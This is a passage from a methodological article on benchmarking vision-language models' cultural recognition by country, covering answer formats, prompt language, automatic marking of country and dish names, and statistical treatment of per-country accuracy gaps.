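Southern Africa ranks joint eleventh of the 16 regions in the open-ended format but first in multiple choice with similar options. Its score is the same with similar and random options, although neighbouring countries ought to be harder to tell apart. In Central and South America, the models did slightly better with similar options than with random ones.

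South Africa scored 38.5% open-ended, 82.9% with random options and 94.4% with similar ones. The most likely reason is that an uncertain model picks the best-known country on the list, which is South Africa when the other options are Botswana, Zimbabwe and Mozambique. A random list sometimes includes the United States or India, which models name too often. Luxembourg scored 62.3% with random options but only 21.9% with similar ones, because the similar options are its better-known neighbours, Germany, France and Belgium.

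*V-FAT* (2026), which tests whether models follow a picture or the expectations that text creates, provides some support for this explanation. Those expectations led to errors in 31.9% of multiple-choice answers and 17.1% of open-ended ones.

But fame can't be the whole explanation. With similar options, the models also scored 83.4% on Namibia and 82.1% on Botswana, which they could not have done by always choosing South Africa. They may recognise the landscape. The options may also reveal the answer, because if every wrong option borders the correct country, the correct country is often the only one that borders all the others. Given Namibia, Zambia, Zimbabwe, South Africa and Botswana, a person with a good map could pick Botswana without seeing the photograph.

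Nobody has shown that the models work out answers from the options alone. A tester can check by asking the same questions without the pictures. When *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish picture test, removed the images, multiple-choice accuracy fell to between 4% and 29%, so its options revealed little by themselves.

Islands have no land neighbours, so the researchers must have chosen the wrong options for questions about them in some other way. Accuracy for Mauritius, the Seychelles and Réunion was above 90% with similar options and 12 to 22 points lower with random ones, so the "similar" options were evidently easier. The study has no East African region, so it probably counts these islands as Southern Africa. If so, they raise that region's average.

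The result for North Korea is even odder. The models named it correctly for 47.3% of its photographs in the open-ended format but chose it for only 25.6% when it was on a list of similar countries. A model that can produce the right answer unaided shouldn't do worse when that answer is listed. The cause may be that the two Koreas' official names are easy to confuse.

The similar format is therefore a poor basis for comparing countries, since each country is tested against different wrong options. A fairer design puts countries into fixed groups, such as Azerbaijan, Armenia, Georgia, Turkey and Iran, and offers the same five options for every photograph from the group, so the list gives no hint of the answer. A model that always answers "Turkey" scores 100% on Turkey and zero on the other four, so the tester can see the habit at once.

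*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that superficial changes to option labels and separators shifted accuracy considerably and often reversed the ranking of models. Testers should therefore try several layouts before drawing conclusions from a small difference, and use the same layouts for every country.

Some tests described as open-ended still depend on a list of answers. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 four-option questions about pictures of local life in 30 countries. People who knew the countries well chose the pictures and wrote the questions. The researchers also tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, with the options hidden, and took as its answer whichever of the four it assigned the highest probability. Its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 30%. *Cultural awareness in AI* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the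 university that led the project, describes this as the model generating its own answers. But the model could not give a fifth answer, and blind guessing would still have scored 25%.

### What the Country211 results can support

Kadiyala and colleagues report two statistical tests. The first, a chi-square test, compares the six models, and its very small p-values show that some are more accurate than others. Neither this test nor the second examines the gap between countries.

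The second test, Cochran's Q, checks whether accuracy on the same photographs differs between *k* conditions, such as five prompt languages. Let *C*ⱼ be the number of correct answers under condition *j*, *C̄* the average of those numbers, and *R*ᵢ the number of conditions under which the model gets photograph *i* right. Then

Q = *k*(*k* − 1) Σⱼ(*C*ⱼ − *C̄*)² / Σᵢ*R*ᵢ(*k* − *R*ᵢ).

The numerator is a sum of squares, and *R*ᵢ always lies between 0 and *k*, so Q cannot be negative. Yet every value the researchers report is negative, from −0.952 to −0.073, with a p-value of about 1, so something went wrong in the calculation. The test therefore does not support their conclusion that rotating the pictures, removing the colour or changing the prompt language makes no significant difference to overall accuracy. Their averages show accuracy falling when they rotated the pictures.

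The accuracy figures don't depend on either test. South Asia's average comes from 800 photographs and Central America's from 700, and a different random sample would probably change the difference between them by no more than about five points. The gaps of 38 and 17.5 points are therefore far too large to be accidents of sampling, but the gap of 0.7 points is small enough to be one. Each country has only 100 photographs, so its score could easily be off by up to ten points, and testing six models on the same photographs does little to reduce that error.

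Most of the photographs are general scenes. The researchers sorted them into nine categories, which include buildings, landscapes, people, signs and clothing but not food or festivals. Models did best when the picture showed the outside of a building or text in the local language. Pictures of a single item can be much easier to place. In *World in a Frame* (2025), ten models correctly identified the country of a single dish 69.4% of the time on average. Answer options should raise or lower accuracy for a country in the same way when the pictures show dishes or garments, but the regional gaps may differ in size.

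Newer models still identify some countries from scenes more reliably than others. *TimeSpot* (2026) reports that nearly all the models tested, including GPT-5 mini, identified the United States in roughly 85% to 95% of cases. Results for Panama were middling overall, and some models did very badly.

### From region to item, or from item to region

A question can test the same fact by naming the country, as in "What do people in Azerbaijan eat at weddings?", or by asking the model for the country, as in "Where do people eat this at weddings?" *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directions using 313 question templates about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. About 31% of the questions concern food and 20% concern holidays, celebrations and leisure.

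Each fact appears in three multiple-choice questions with four options each. Two are text only: in one, the model is given a region and chooses the item, and in the other it is given the item and chooses the region. The third replaces the item's name with a picture and a phrase such as "this food". The researchers tested twelve models, using only English questions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

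| Region | Region to item, text | Item to region, text | Item to region, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| United Kingdom | 66.0 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| China | 61.9 | 67.8 | 82.2 |
| South Korea | 58.6 | 67.0 | 78.2 |
| Mexico | 59.1 | 55.0 | 77.1 |
| Spain | 58.2 | 55.2 | 72.9 |
| Indonesia | 52.8 | 59.0 | 73.5 |
| Greece | 54.4 | 48.4 | 74.6 |
| Iran | 52.1 | 46.3 | 70.3 |
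| Azerbaijan | 54.1 | 43.5 | 65.6 |
| Northern Nigeria | 44.4 | 48.3 | 67.1 |
| West Java | 44.2 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethiopia | 43.8 | 37.5 | 64.7 |
| Assam | 46.6 | 38.0 | 57.1 |
| Algeria | 50.7 | 36.8 | 53.3 |
| North Korea | 49.5 | 35.5 | 55.5 |

Reversing the text question, so that models had to choose the region instead of the item, lowered the overall average only slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%. But the gap between the highest and lowest regions grew from 22 points to 42. South Korea's lead over Azerbaijan, for example, grew from 4 points to 24.

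Tan and colleagues suggest that models default to well-known regions when they don't know where an item belongs. That would explain why the average barely changed. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is unsure gains points on American items and loses them on Algerian ones. It can't do this when the question already names the country, so giving the model a region and asking for the item gives a better idea of what it knows about Algeria. Giving it an item and asking for the region also measures which countries it favours.

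This comparison of directions used only text. Pictures were added only to the item-to-region questions, where they raised the average to 69.8% and narrowed the widest gap to 29 points. Part of that improvement may come from local scenery or other clues in the pictures, because the instructions given to the image generator included the region.

The researchers compared their generated pictures with real photographs for 100 facts. Three models averaged 74.7% on the generated pictures and 76.3% on the real ones, which suggests the two sets are about equally difficult overall. But the people who found the real photographs looked for ones that best represented each item, so both sets may be unusually typical.

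A reverse picture test, which gives the country and asks for the dish, would be easy to build. The tester could show four dishes and ask which one people eat in Azerbaijan, or show one dish, say it comes from Azerbaijan and ask for its name. If a model does well on these questions but answers "Turkey" or "Uzbekistan" when asked for the country, it can recognise the food but has trouble choosing between countries.

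### The language of the prompt

Asking in the local language might help a model use what it learned from local texts, or it might hurt because the model handles that language poorly. CVQA provides every question in both English and a local language, covering 31 languages in all. When the questions were in the local language instead of English, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35.5%. GPT-4o's fell only from 75.4% to 74.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 66.9% to 68.5%.

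LLaVA scored 60.7% on Brazilian questions in English and 51.2% in Portuguese. On Mongolian questions, it scored 40.0% in English and 27.6% in Mongolian, barely better than guessing. Romero and colleagues warn that comparisons between countries may be unfair because some teams wrote harder questions than others. Comparing scores on the same questions in two languages avoids most of that problem.

In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) divided each model's accuracy on Western material by its accuracy on East Asian material, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. The tasks were naming household objects, answering questions about pictures and identifying the emotions that artworks evoke. Nearly all the models did better on the Western material. Prompting in Chinese instead of English reduced the ratio in 15 of 30 comparisons, no more often than expected by chance.

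They then trained models that differed mainly in their language model. One used Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, and the other used Baichuan 2, which had a balanced mix of the two. On picture questions from English-speaking countries and China, Chinese prompts lowered the ratio from 1.45 to 1.17 for the Baichuan model but did not lower it for the Llama model. Prompting in a language seems to help when the model was trained on a lot of text in that language. Even then, the effect depends on the task. For household objects, Chinese prompts raised the Baichuan model's ratio from 1.07 to 1.19.

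The ratio can fall even when a model gets no more accurate on East Asian questions. In the Baichuan result, accuracy on the Chinese questions rose from 42.8% to 47.6%, while Western accuracy fell from 62.0% to 55.5%. But when Qwen-VL, an existing Chinese–English model, answered the same questions in Chinese, its ratio fell from 1.23 to 1.07 although its accuracy dropped on both halves. One of the 15 reductions comes from a model that answered only 0.4% of the object questions correctly in Chinese, for either region. Testers who report a ratio should therefore report both accuracies too.

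The prompt language made little difference on Country211. Kadiyala and colleagues asked the multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, and average accuracy changed by less than 2%, with little change for most countries. Spanish prompts improved accuracy on photographs of Spain but not noticeably on those of Latin America, while Portuguese prompts improved it for Brazil and lowered it for Portugal. The researchers say that this partly contradicts the findings of Ananthram and colleagues.

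Three differences help reconcile these results. Kadiyala and colleagues asked one short question throughout, so a model needed to understand only that sentence and some country names, whereas CVQA's questions vary, and a model that misreads one is likely to get it wrong. The five languages used on Country211 are among the most widely spoken in the world, while CVQA includes Breton, Javanese and Mongolian. Finally, the large losses in CVQA are in older, weaker models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed by less than two points there as well.

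An average over 211 countries can also hide an effect. If Spanish prompts raised accuracy by ten points in 20 countries and did nothing elsewhere, the overall average would rise by less than one point. Ananthram and colleagues compared two regions, so gains in one and losses in the other would change their ratio even if they cancelled out in an average.

Later work hasn't settled how the prompt's language affects results. *CulturALL* (2026), a test without pictures, reports accuracy 8.08% lower with English translations than with the original questions in 14 languages. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) reports no reliable gain from matching the prompt language to the material, and in *ArtECulture* (2026) one model did best on English-speaking culture whichever of three languages the prompt used. The last two papers are about emotional responses, and language may affect these differently from recognising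 a dish. For food, clothing and festivals, the missing experiment would show the same models the same photographs from each country, ask about them in every language, and report each combination separately.

### Which form for which purpose

To test how well a model serves its users, a tester should ask an open-ended question, since users don't supply a list of countries with their photographs. The question should be in the language those users would use, with an English version for comparison. It should say whether a territory counts as a country. It shouldn't include remarks about where the photograph was taken, because misleading remarks of that kind led models to wrong answers in the WorldCuisines test.

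Multiple choice is more useful than open answers for working out why a model fails. If a model can't name Azerbaijan unaided but picks it from a list of random countries, it has at least recognised the broad region. A fixed list of neighbouring countries then shows whether it can tell Azerbaijan from Georgia or Iran. If a tester suspects that a model recognises the food but favours a more famous country, it is better to name the country and ask which item comes from it.

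When comparing an old version of a model with a new one, consistency matters more than format. The tester should keep the photographs, wording, options and layout the same, and include some open-ended questions in case the new version has only become better at choosing from lists.

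## Scoring the answers and calculating the gap

To calculate a model's accuracy for each country, testers have to mark its answers right or wrong. When there are thousands of answers, they usually use a program, and programs make mistakes. If a program rejects more correct answers for Myanmar than for the UK, the marking alone creates an accuracy gap.

### Marking the country

Published tests compare the answer with the correct country in different ways. *World in a Frame* required an exact match but allowed known variants of a country's name. Kim and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the correct country or culture word for word. Irawan and colleagues published the reverse rule, which counts an answer as right if it is a *substring* of an accepted label, meaning an unbroken run of the label's letters. The table shows how each rule would mark some possible answers for a Nigerian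 dish if "Nigeria" were the only accepted label.

| Answer | Answer must equal label | Answer must contain label | Label must contain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | right | right | right |
| Niger | wrong | wrong | right |
| Nigerian | wrong | right | wrong |
| This dish comes from Nigeria. | wrong | right | wrong |
| Probably Ghana, but Nigeria has a similar dish. | wrong | right | wrong |

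The substring rule would also accept "Oman" for Romania, and the test by Irawan and colleagues covers both Nigeria and Romania. Applied strictly, the rule would accept a blank answer. It rejects every full sentence, but that matters less here. The researchers asked the models to return the names in a fixed format, so most answers were probably a word or two. In one table, they call the measure "exact matching", so the program may have been stricter than the published formula.

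The rule that Kim and colleagues used can score full-sentence answers, but it also rewards hedging. Their questions about clothing and festivals also asked which visual cues the model had used, which invites long answers. If the correct answer was Azerbaijan, a model that chose Turkey but added that people in Azerbaijan wear something similar would be marked correct. Scores also depend on which labels are accepted. The researchers accepted nine for the UK, including "Irish", so a model that mistook a British dish for an Irish one would still be marked correct. They list no alternatives for Myanmar. If they used none, "Burmese" was marked wrong, which would have reduced Myanmar's already low score.

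A safer procedure is to ask only for the country and keep a list of accepted names for each one, including adjectives and former names such as "Burma". Matching whole words keeps the program from counting "Nigeria" as "Niger". A person can then read the answers that name no country or more than one.

### Marking the name of a dish

Dish names are harder to mark because their spelling varies, especially when they come from another script. The program in *World in a Frame* splits the answer and the label into single characters and pairs of neighbouring characters. For single characters and pairs separately, it divides the number found in both the answer and the label by the number found in either. The final score is 0.7 times the result for pairs plus 0.3 times the result for single characters, and an answer needs at least 0.4 to pass.

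Suppose the label is "plov" and the model answers "palov". The names share two of five letter pairs and four of five letters, so the score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the answer passes. "Pilaf" scores only 0.09 and fails, although many English speakers would use that word for the dish. "Azerbaijani plov" also fails, with 0.23, because the extra word lowers the score. A wrong answer can pass when two dishes share a long word, as when "chicken soup" scores 0.49 against "chicken curry".

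Two of the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen answers by hand. The program had marked 95 of the dish names and all 100 of the countries correctly. With a sample of that size, its true accuracy on dish names could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The sample came from only two of the ten models and averaged about three answers per country, too few to show whether the program makes more marking errors for some countries than for others.

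Kim and colleagues had a second language model, GLM-4-Plus, mark the dish names against the accepted names. They told it to accept names in English or the local language without requiring an exact match, and to reject a wrong name even if the description was close. Such a judge can know that plov is a kind of pilaf, but it may not know an uncommon Burmese name. GLM-4-Plus also comes from the same company as one of the three models it marked. The results show no sign of favouritism, but a tester can easily remove the possibility by choosing a judge from another company. In Pothen, a museum test, a model judge disagreed with human markers on about one field in eight.

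Errors that affect every country equally make a gap look smaller. If the marker rejects a share *r* of right answers and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones, a true accuracy *p* becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

With *r* and *a* both at 5%, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 27. Error rates that differ between countries are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% for both the UK and Myanmar, and the marker accepts no wrong answers but rejects 2% of the correct answers for the UK and 15% of those for Myanmar. The measured scores are then 78% and 68%. A tester can check for this by having people who know each cuisine mark the same number of answers from every country, perhaps 50 each.

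### Why the country and the dish need separate scores

Irawan and colleagues asked for the item's name and its country in a single question but scored the two separately. GPT-4o's results in the test by Kim and colleagues show why this is necessary. On the original food photographs, it named 85% of the Azerbaijani dishes correctly but identified the country for only 33% of them. For dishes from Myanmar, the figures were 33% and 76%.

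The model usually recognised Azerbaijani food but placed it in another country, whereas it usually recognised that food was from Myanmar but couldn't name it. A developer would need different training examples to fix these two problems. Averaging the two scores hides the difference, because the averages are similar, at 59% for Azerbaijan and 55% for Myanmar. A score that required both answers to be right would also hide it, since it could be no higher than 33% for either country.

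### How much of a gap could be chance

Suppose a model gets 82 of 100 pictures right for country A and 61 of 100 for country B. The gap is 21 points, but a different set of 200 pictures would give a somewhat different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The *standard error* estimates how much a score would typically vary from one draw to the next. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent pictures, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.8 points for A and 4.9 for B.

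The two countries have different pictures, so the standard error of the gap is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.61 × 0.39/100) = 0.062,

or 6.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 9 to 33 points. The model is very probably better on country A, but the gap could be modest or very large.

With 30 pictures per country and the same rates, the standard error is 11.3 points and the interval runs from −1 to 43. The interval includes both zero and 40, so the tester can't rule out that the two countries are equal or that the gap is 40 points, and it would be a mistake to report that the model treats them alike. At this size, one picture can change whether the interval includes zero. It does with 24 right against 18, but just excludes it with 25 against 18.

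These intervals reflect only the random variation in which pictures were sampled. If country B's photographs are harder to recognise or its labels are wrong, the whole interval will be shifted, and adding more pictures of the same kind won't correct it.

The usual formula also understates the uncertainty in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets everything right. GPT-4o identified the country in all 33 Korean food pictures, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could make mistakes on another 33 pictures.

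Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 33 out of 33, the Wilson interval runs from 90% to 100%. For countries A and B in the example, a standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals gives a gap of 8.5 to 32.6 points, almost the same as before. The choice of interval therefore matters mainly for small samples and extreme scores.

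A tester can also work out in advance how many pictures to collect. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models, and the equivalent for two countries is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

pictures per country, where *d* is the true gap. This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. If the true accuracies are 80% and 70%, each country needs about 290 pictures. For 80% and 75%, it needs about 1,090.

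### Comparing two versions of a model

To check whether a new version of a model has a smaller gap, a developer can test both versions on the same pictures, which makes the comparison more precise. Miller recommends working with the difference between the two versions' scores on each picture, because two models tend to get the same questions right or wrong.

Suppose the new version scores 84% on country A and 71% on country B, so the gap falls from 21 points to 13. On A's 100 pictures, the new version corrects five old mistakes and makes three new ones; on B's it corrects 14 and makes four. If *g* is the share of pictures gained and *l* the share lost, the standard error of the change for one country is

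√((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²)/*n*).

That is 2.8 points for A and 4.1 for B. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives 5.0 for the change in the gap. The measured gap has narrowed by 8 points, give or take 10, so the developer can't yet say that the true gap has narrowed. Treating the four scores as if they came from four separate sets of pictures would have given a margin of 17 points.

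### Several pictures of one dish

All the formulas so far assume independent pictures. If a model doesn't know mohinga, a Burmese fish and noodle soup, it will probably fail on all five photographs of it, so the fifth tells the tester little that the first did not. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of pictures per dish and *ρ* measures how similar the results for the same dish are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different dishes, and 1 if the model always gets all the pictures of a dish right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of pictures by the design effect gives the number of independent pictures that would be equally informative.

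If country B's 100 photographs show 20 dishes five times each and *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the photographs give about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the same is true of country A, the standard error of the 21-point gap rises from 6.2 to 10.8 points, and the interval widens to between about zero and 42 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics problems, many of which were variants of the same template. When a test of 100 problems used 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. When it used ten variants of each of ten templates, the score varied by 9.2 points. *ρ* was about 0.74 for these problems but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project, so a tester has to estimate *ρ* from actual results instead of using a figure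 from another test.

Kim and colleagues required at least one type of food for every four pictures, so a country's 33 photographs might show as few as eight types. The 988 single-dish pictures in *World in a Frame* show 247 dishes in four versions each, or about eight dishes per country. The edited copies add very little independent evidence about how well a model recognises a country's food.

When a test includes several pictures of the same dish, testers can use *clustered* standard errors, which account for how far the results for those pictures rise or fall together. In one reading test that Miller examined, where many questions shared a passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs many dishes. Qiu found that with ten templates, intervals from a similar method, which redraws whole templates at random, contained the true score only 85% of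 the time. Money is therefore usually better spent on new dishes than on new photographs of old ones.

Asking a model about the same picture ten times reduces the randomness in its answers but doesn't add pictures to the sample. Miller advises averaging the repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error.

### Why "best minus worst" misleads

The difference between a model's scores for its best and worst countries can be large even if its true accuracy is the same for every country. If that accuracy were 28% for each of 211 countries, and the model were tested on 100 independent pictures from each, the standard error of a country's score would be 4.5 points. Most scores would be close to 28%, but the highest would typically be about 41% and the lowest about 16%, a gap of roughly 25 points due to chance alone.

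The spread also depends on the number of countries. If a model's true accuracy were the same for every country, chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points with five countries and about 17 with twenty. A model could therefore seem more biased than another because its developer tested it on more countries.

A better measure of the overall spread is the variance of the countries' scores minus the variance expected from chance. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, with 30 pictures per country and an average accuracy of 28%. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 8.2 points, so the real differences between countries have a standard deviation of √(12² − 8.2²) = 8.8 points.

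*Pooling* improves the estimate for each country by moving its score towards the average of all countries, and moves it further when the score is based on fewer pictures. The weight on the country's own score is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²), where *τ* is the standard deviation of the real differences between countries and *σ* is the standard error of that country's score. Suppose *τ* is 10 points, the average is 28% and a country scores 50%. With 100 pictures, the weight is 0.80 and the pooled estimate is 46%, while with ten pictures the weight falls to 0.29 and the estimate to 34%.

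Pooling moves the scores of countries with few pictures towards the average. This stops a country from topping the table because the model happened to get a few pictures right, but it can also hide a real failure by raising the poor score of a low-resource country with few pictures. The tester should publish the raw score and the number of pictures next to the pooled estimate, and may do better to pool within regions.

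Looking for gaps between particular countries raises a similar problem. Among 211 countries there are 22,155 pairs, and if every pair were equal, about 1,100 would still show a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. If A and B were truly equal, a gap as large as their 21 points would occur about 7 times in 10,000. That is convincing if A and B are two of five countries, because the threshold for ten pairs is 50 in 10,000, but not if the tester picked them from 211, where the threshold is about 0.02 in 10,000.

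The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It allows some false findings but is meant to keep them to about 5% of all reported findings. Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) used it in *NORMVIZ* to test in which of 16 countries fine-tuning had improved a model's grasp of social norms. For each country, they redrew the test items at random many times and recalculated the improvement, then corrected for testing so many countries.

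The simplest remedy is to choose the comparison before seeing any results. A tester who specifies one comparison in advance, such as South Korea against Azerbaijan or a list of well-covered countries against a list of low-resource ones, needs no correction for multiple comparisons. A tester who wants to find the country where the model does worst can use half the pictures to identify it and the other half to measure how badly the model does.

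### Correcting for guesses and for difficulty

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *c* of the questions and picks at random from *k* options on the rest, its accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*. Solving for *c* gives the usual correction:

(accuracy − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

In the five-option Country211 test by Kadiyala and colleagues, the models averaged 85.5% for South Asia and 68.0% for Central America when the wrong options were random. Corrected for guessing, these scores become (0.855 − 0.2)/0.8 = 82% and (0.68 − 0.2)/0.8 = 60%. The gap grows from 17.5 points to 22, which is still well below the 38 points in the open-ended format. The standard error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make the gap any more certain.

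The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out three of the five options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of those lucky guesses as knowledge. The formula also does not remove the advantage that Turkey gets from a model that names Turkey whenever it is unsure.

One country's pictures may be harder to recognise than another's, and a human baseline adjusts for this. For each country, the tester subtracts the model's score from the score of people who know the culture, then compares the two shortfalls. Suppose people from country A score 95% on their pictures and people from country B score 80% on theirs, while the model scores 82% and 61%. The model falls short by 13 points for country A and 19 for country B. The model's original gap of 21 points between the countries shrinks to 6, because the human scores also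 differ by 15 points.

The result is less certain than the original gap because the human scores have errors too. If each group's score comes from 100 answers and the tester treats all four scores as independent, the 6 points have a margin of about 15 either way. Comparing people and model picture by picture would usually narrow this margin. The subtraction is also valid only if the two groups know their own cultures equally well, so students from one country's capital are a poor comparison for home cooks from all over another country.

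### Points and ratios

A tester can express the gap between two accuracies as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change which model appears to have the larger gap. The table compares two imaginary models.

| Model | Country A | Country B | Gap in points | A's accuracy ÷ B's | B's errors ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% | 20 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Second | 30% | 15% | 15 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

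The second model has the smaller gap in points but the larger ratio of accuracies. If the tester compares errors instead, the first model looks worse again. All of these figures are correct, but the gap in points is the easiest to relate to users because it is the number of extra wrong answers that people from country B would get per hundred questions.

Ratios are especially sensitive when scores are low. Irawan and colleagues mapped how much accuracy GPT-5 lost for each country when they edited their pictures, as a share of the country's original score. On such a map, a country that falls from 40% to 30% looks more than twice as badly affected as one that falls from 90% to 80%, though both lose 10 percentage points. Publishing the accuracy before and after editing lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

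### Comparing each country with the model's own average

An average across many models can hide whether they all do badly on the same countries, so Yerukola and colleagues compared each of 21 models with itself. Their test uses pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as whether a plate given as a present in Japan has three koi on it or four, where the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". The model has to classify each picture as culturally significant, offensive or neutral, and scores only if it gets both right.

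The researchers counted how many of the 21 models scored lower for each country than they did overall. The count was 17 for Kenya and India, 16 for Indonesia, and 15 for China, Peru, the United States and Vietnam. It was between three and six for Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France. Strong and weak models have equal weight, so a country's count doesn't depend on how good the models are overall.

The count ignores the size of the difference, so a model a fraction of a point below its average counts as much as one ten points below. One of the 21 models, PaliGemma 2 3B, got no pairs right and so could not fall below its own average anywhere. The models' results also aren't independent, because they were all tested on the same pictures, and a few unusually hard ones could lower most of their scores together.

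Scores are least certain for countries with few pictures. The United States had 92 pairs and Vietnam had 410. For a model that gets 20% of pairs right, the margin of error is about 8 points for the United States and 4 for Vietnam, so the count of 15 for the United States is less reliable than the count of 15 for Vietnam. Because Vietnam has more pairs, it also has more influence on each model's overall result. Averaging the 16 country scores with equal weight would make the benchmark fairer.

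Yerukola and colleagues conclude that countries in the Global South and outside the West are consistently harder for most models. The counts for Kenya, India and Indonesia fit that conclusion, but the United States has the same count as China, and Brazil and Egypt are among the easiest countries. Reporting each country separately shows these exceptions, which averages for "Western" and "non-Western" countries would hide.

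## What tests have found for food, clothing and festivals

A model can recognise most of a country's dishes but hardly any of its festivals, and an average over both won't show the difference. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reported results on its test, CulturalVQA, by country and by kind of item. Later researchers often compare their own tests with it.

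### CulturalVQA as a reference point

Awal and colleagues built a test from pictures on web pages about 11 countries. They showed the pictures to people who were natives of each country or had lived there for at least 18 years. These annotators wrote questions that would be easy for someone from their own culture and hard for an outsider, and skipped about a fifth of the pictures as irrelevant or unfamiliar. The test has 2,378 open-ended questions in English, such as what an Ethiopian woman is using to make coffee (a *jebena*). Each question has one to five answers from local people, and GPT-4 marked the models' answers against these.

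The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-4o, the best model overall, and InternVL 1.5, the best open one.

| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| Canada | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| India | 69.7 | 53.9 |
| United States | 66.8 | 71.4 |
| China | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Germany | 61.5 | 48.7 |
| Turkey | 59.9 | 41.4 |
| Iran | 57.4 | 30.4 |
| Ethiopia | 56.4 | 26.6 |
| Rwanda | 46.4 | 28.7 |
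| Nigeria | 43.3 | 33.9 |

The gap in accuracy between Canada and Ethiopia is 16 points for GPT-4o and 41 for InternVL. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. All the published German scores are multiples of 1/39, so the test probably has only 39 questions about Germany, and a model's accuracy on them could easily be off by 15 points.

Awal and colleagues set a human baseline by scoring each person's answer against the others on the 1,455 questions with at least three answers. GPT-4o scored more than 13 points below people for Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia, but less than 7 points below them for Canada and the United States. Although GPT-4o scored three points higher on Indian questions than on American ones, it was further behind Indians than behind Americans, apparently because the Indian annotators agreed with one another more often.

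This baseline measures agreement, so it can understate what people know. One question asked for the local name of what people were beating in a Nigerian picture, and the answers were *ìlù*, *igba* and "drums". The first two are Yoruba and Igbo drums, so people who knew their own culture could still disagree. Human scores were only 62% for Nigeria and 56% for Rwanda, compared with over 80% for Iran. Comparing models with people may therefore understate how far the models lag in Nigeria and Rwanda. The marking is also uncertain, since GPT-4's marks matched human ones for only 73% to 79% of answers, depending on the model.

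The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of item were hardest. Its abstract and conclusion list clothing among the stronger categories, along with rituals and traditions. In the results, InternVL did best on clothing, but GPT-4o scored about 55% on it, compared with about 63% on rituals, its best category. Both models did worse on food than on rituals and traditions, so the results support a general claim about food, but not about clothing, where the models differed.

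GPT-4 also sorted the questions by what they asked. These are some of the results, again in per cent.

| Subject of the question | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name or type of a dish | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Place linked to a dish | 65.6 | 43.9 |
| Customs around a dish | 59.2 | 51.2 |
| Name or type of a garment | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| Place linked to a garment | 77.3 | 72.7 |
| Customs around a garment | 40.0 | 57.7 |
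| Celebrations (traditions) | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| Celebrations (rituals) | 86.8 | 64.2 |

GPT-4o was much better at linking a garment to a place than at explaining the customs around it. But some of these groups of questions are very small. The two scores for linking a garment to a place correspond to 17 and 16 right answers out of 22.

People scored between 71% and 75% in every category, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain why models did better in some categories than others. The amount of training material probably doesn't explain it either. Awal and colleagues searched 1.3 million examples from a collection used to train InternVL for the answers to their questions. After they adjusted for the number of answers in each category, food made up 46.6% of the matches and clothing 6.5%, yet InternVL scored highest on clothing.

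### Food: names, countries and regions

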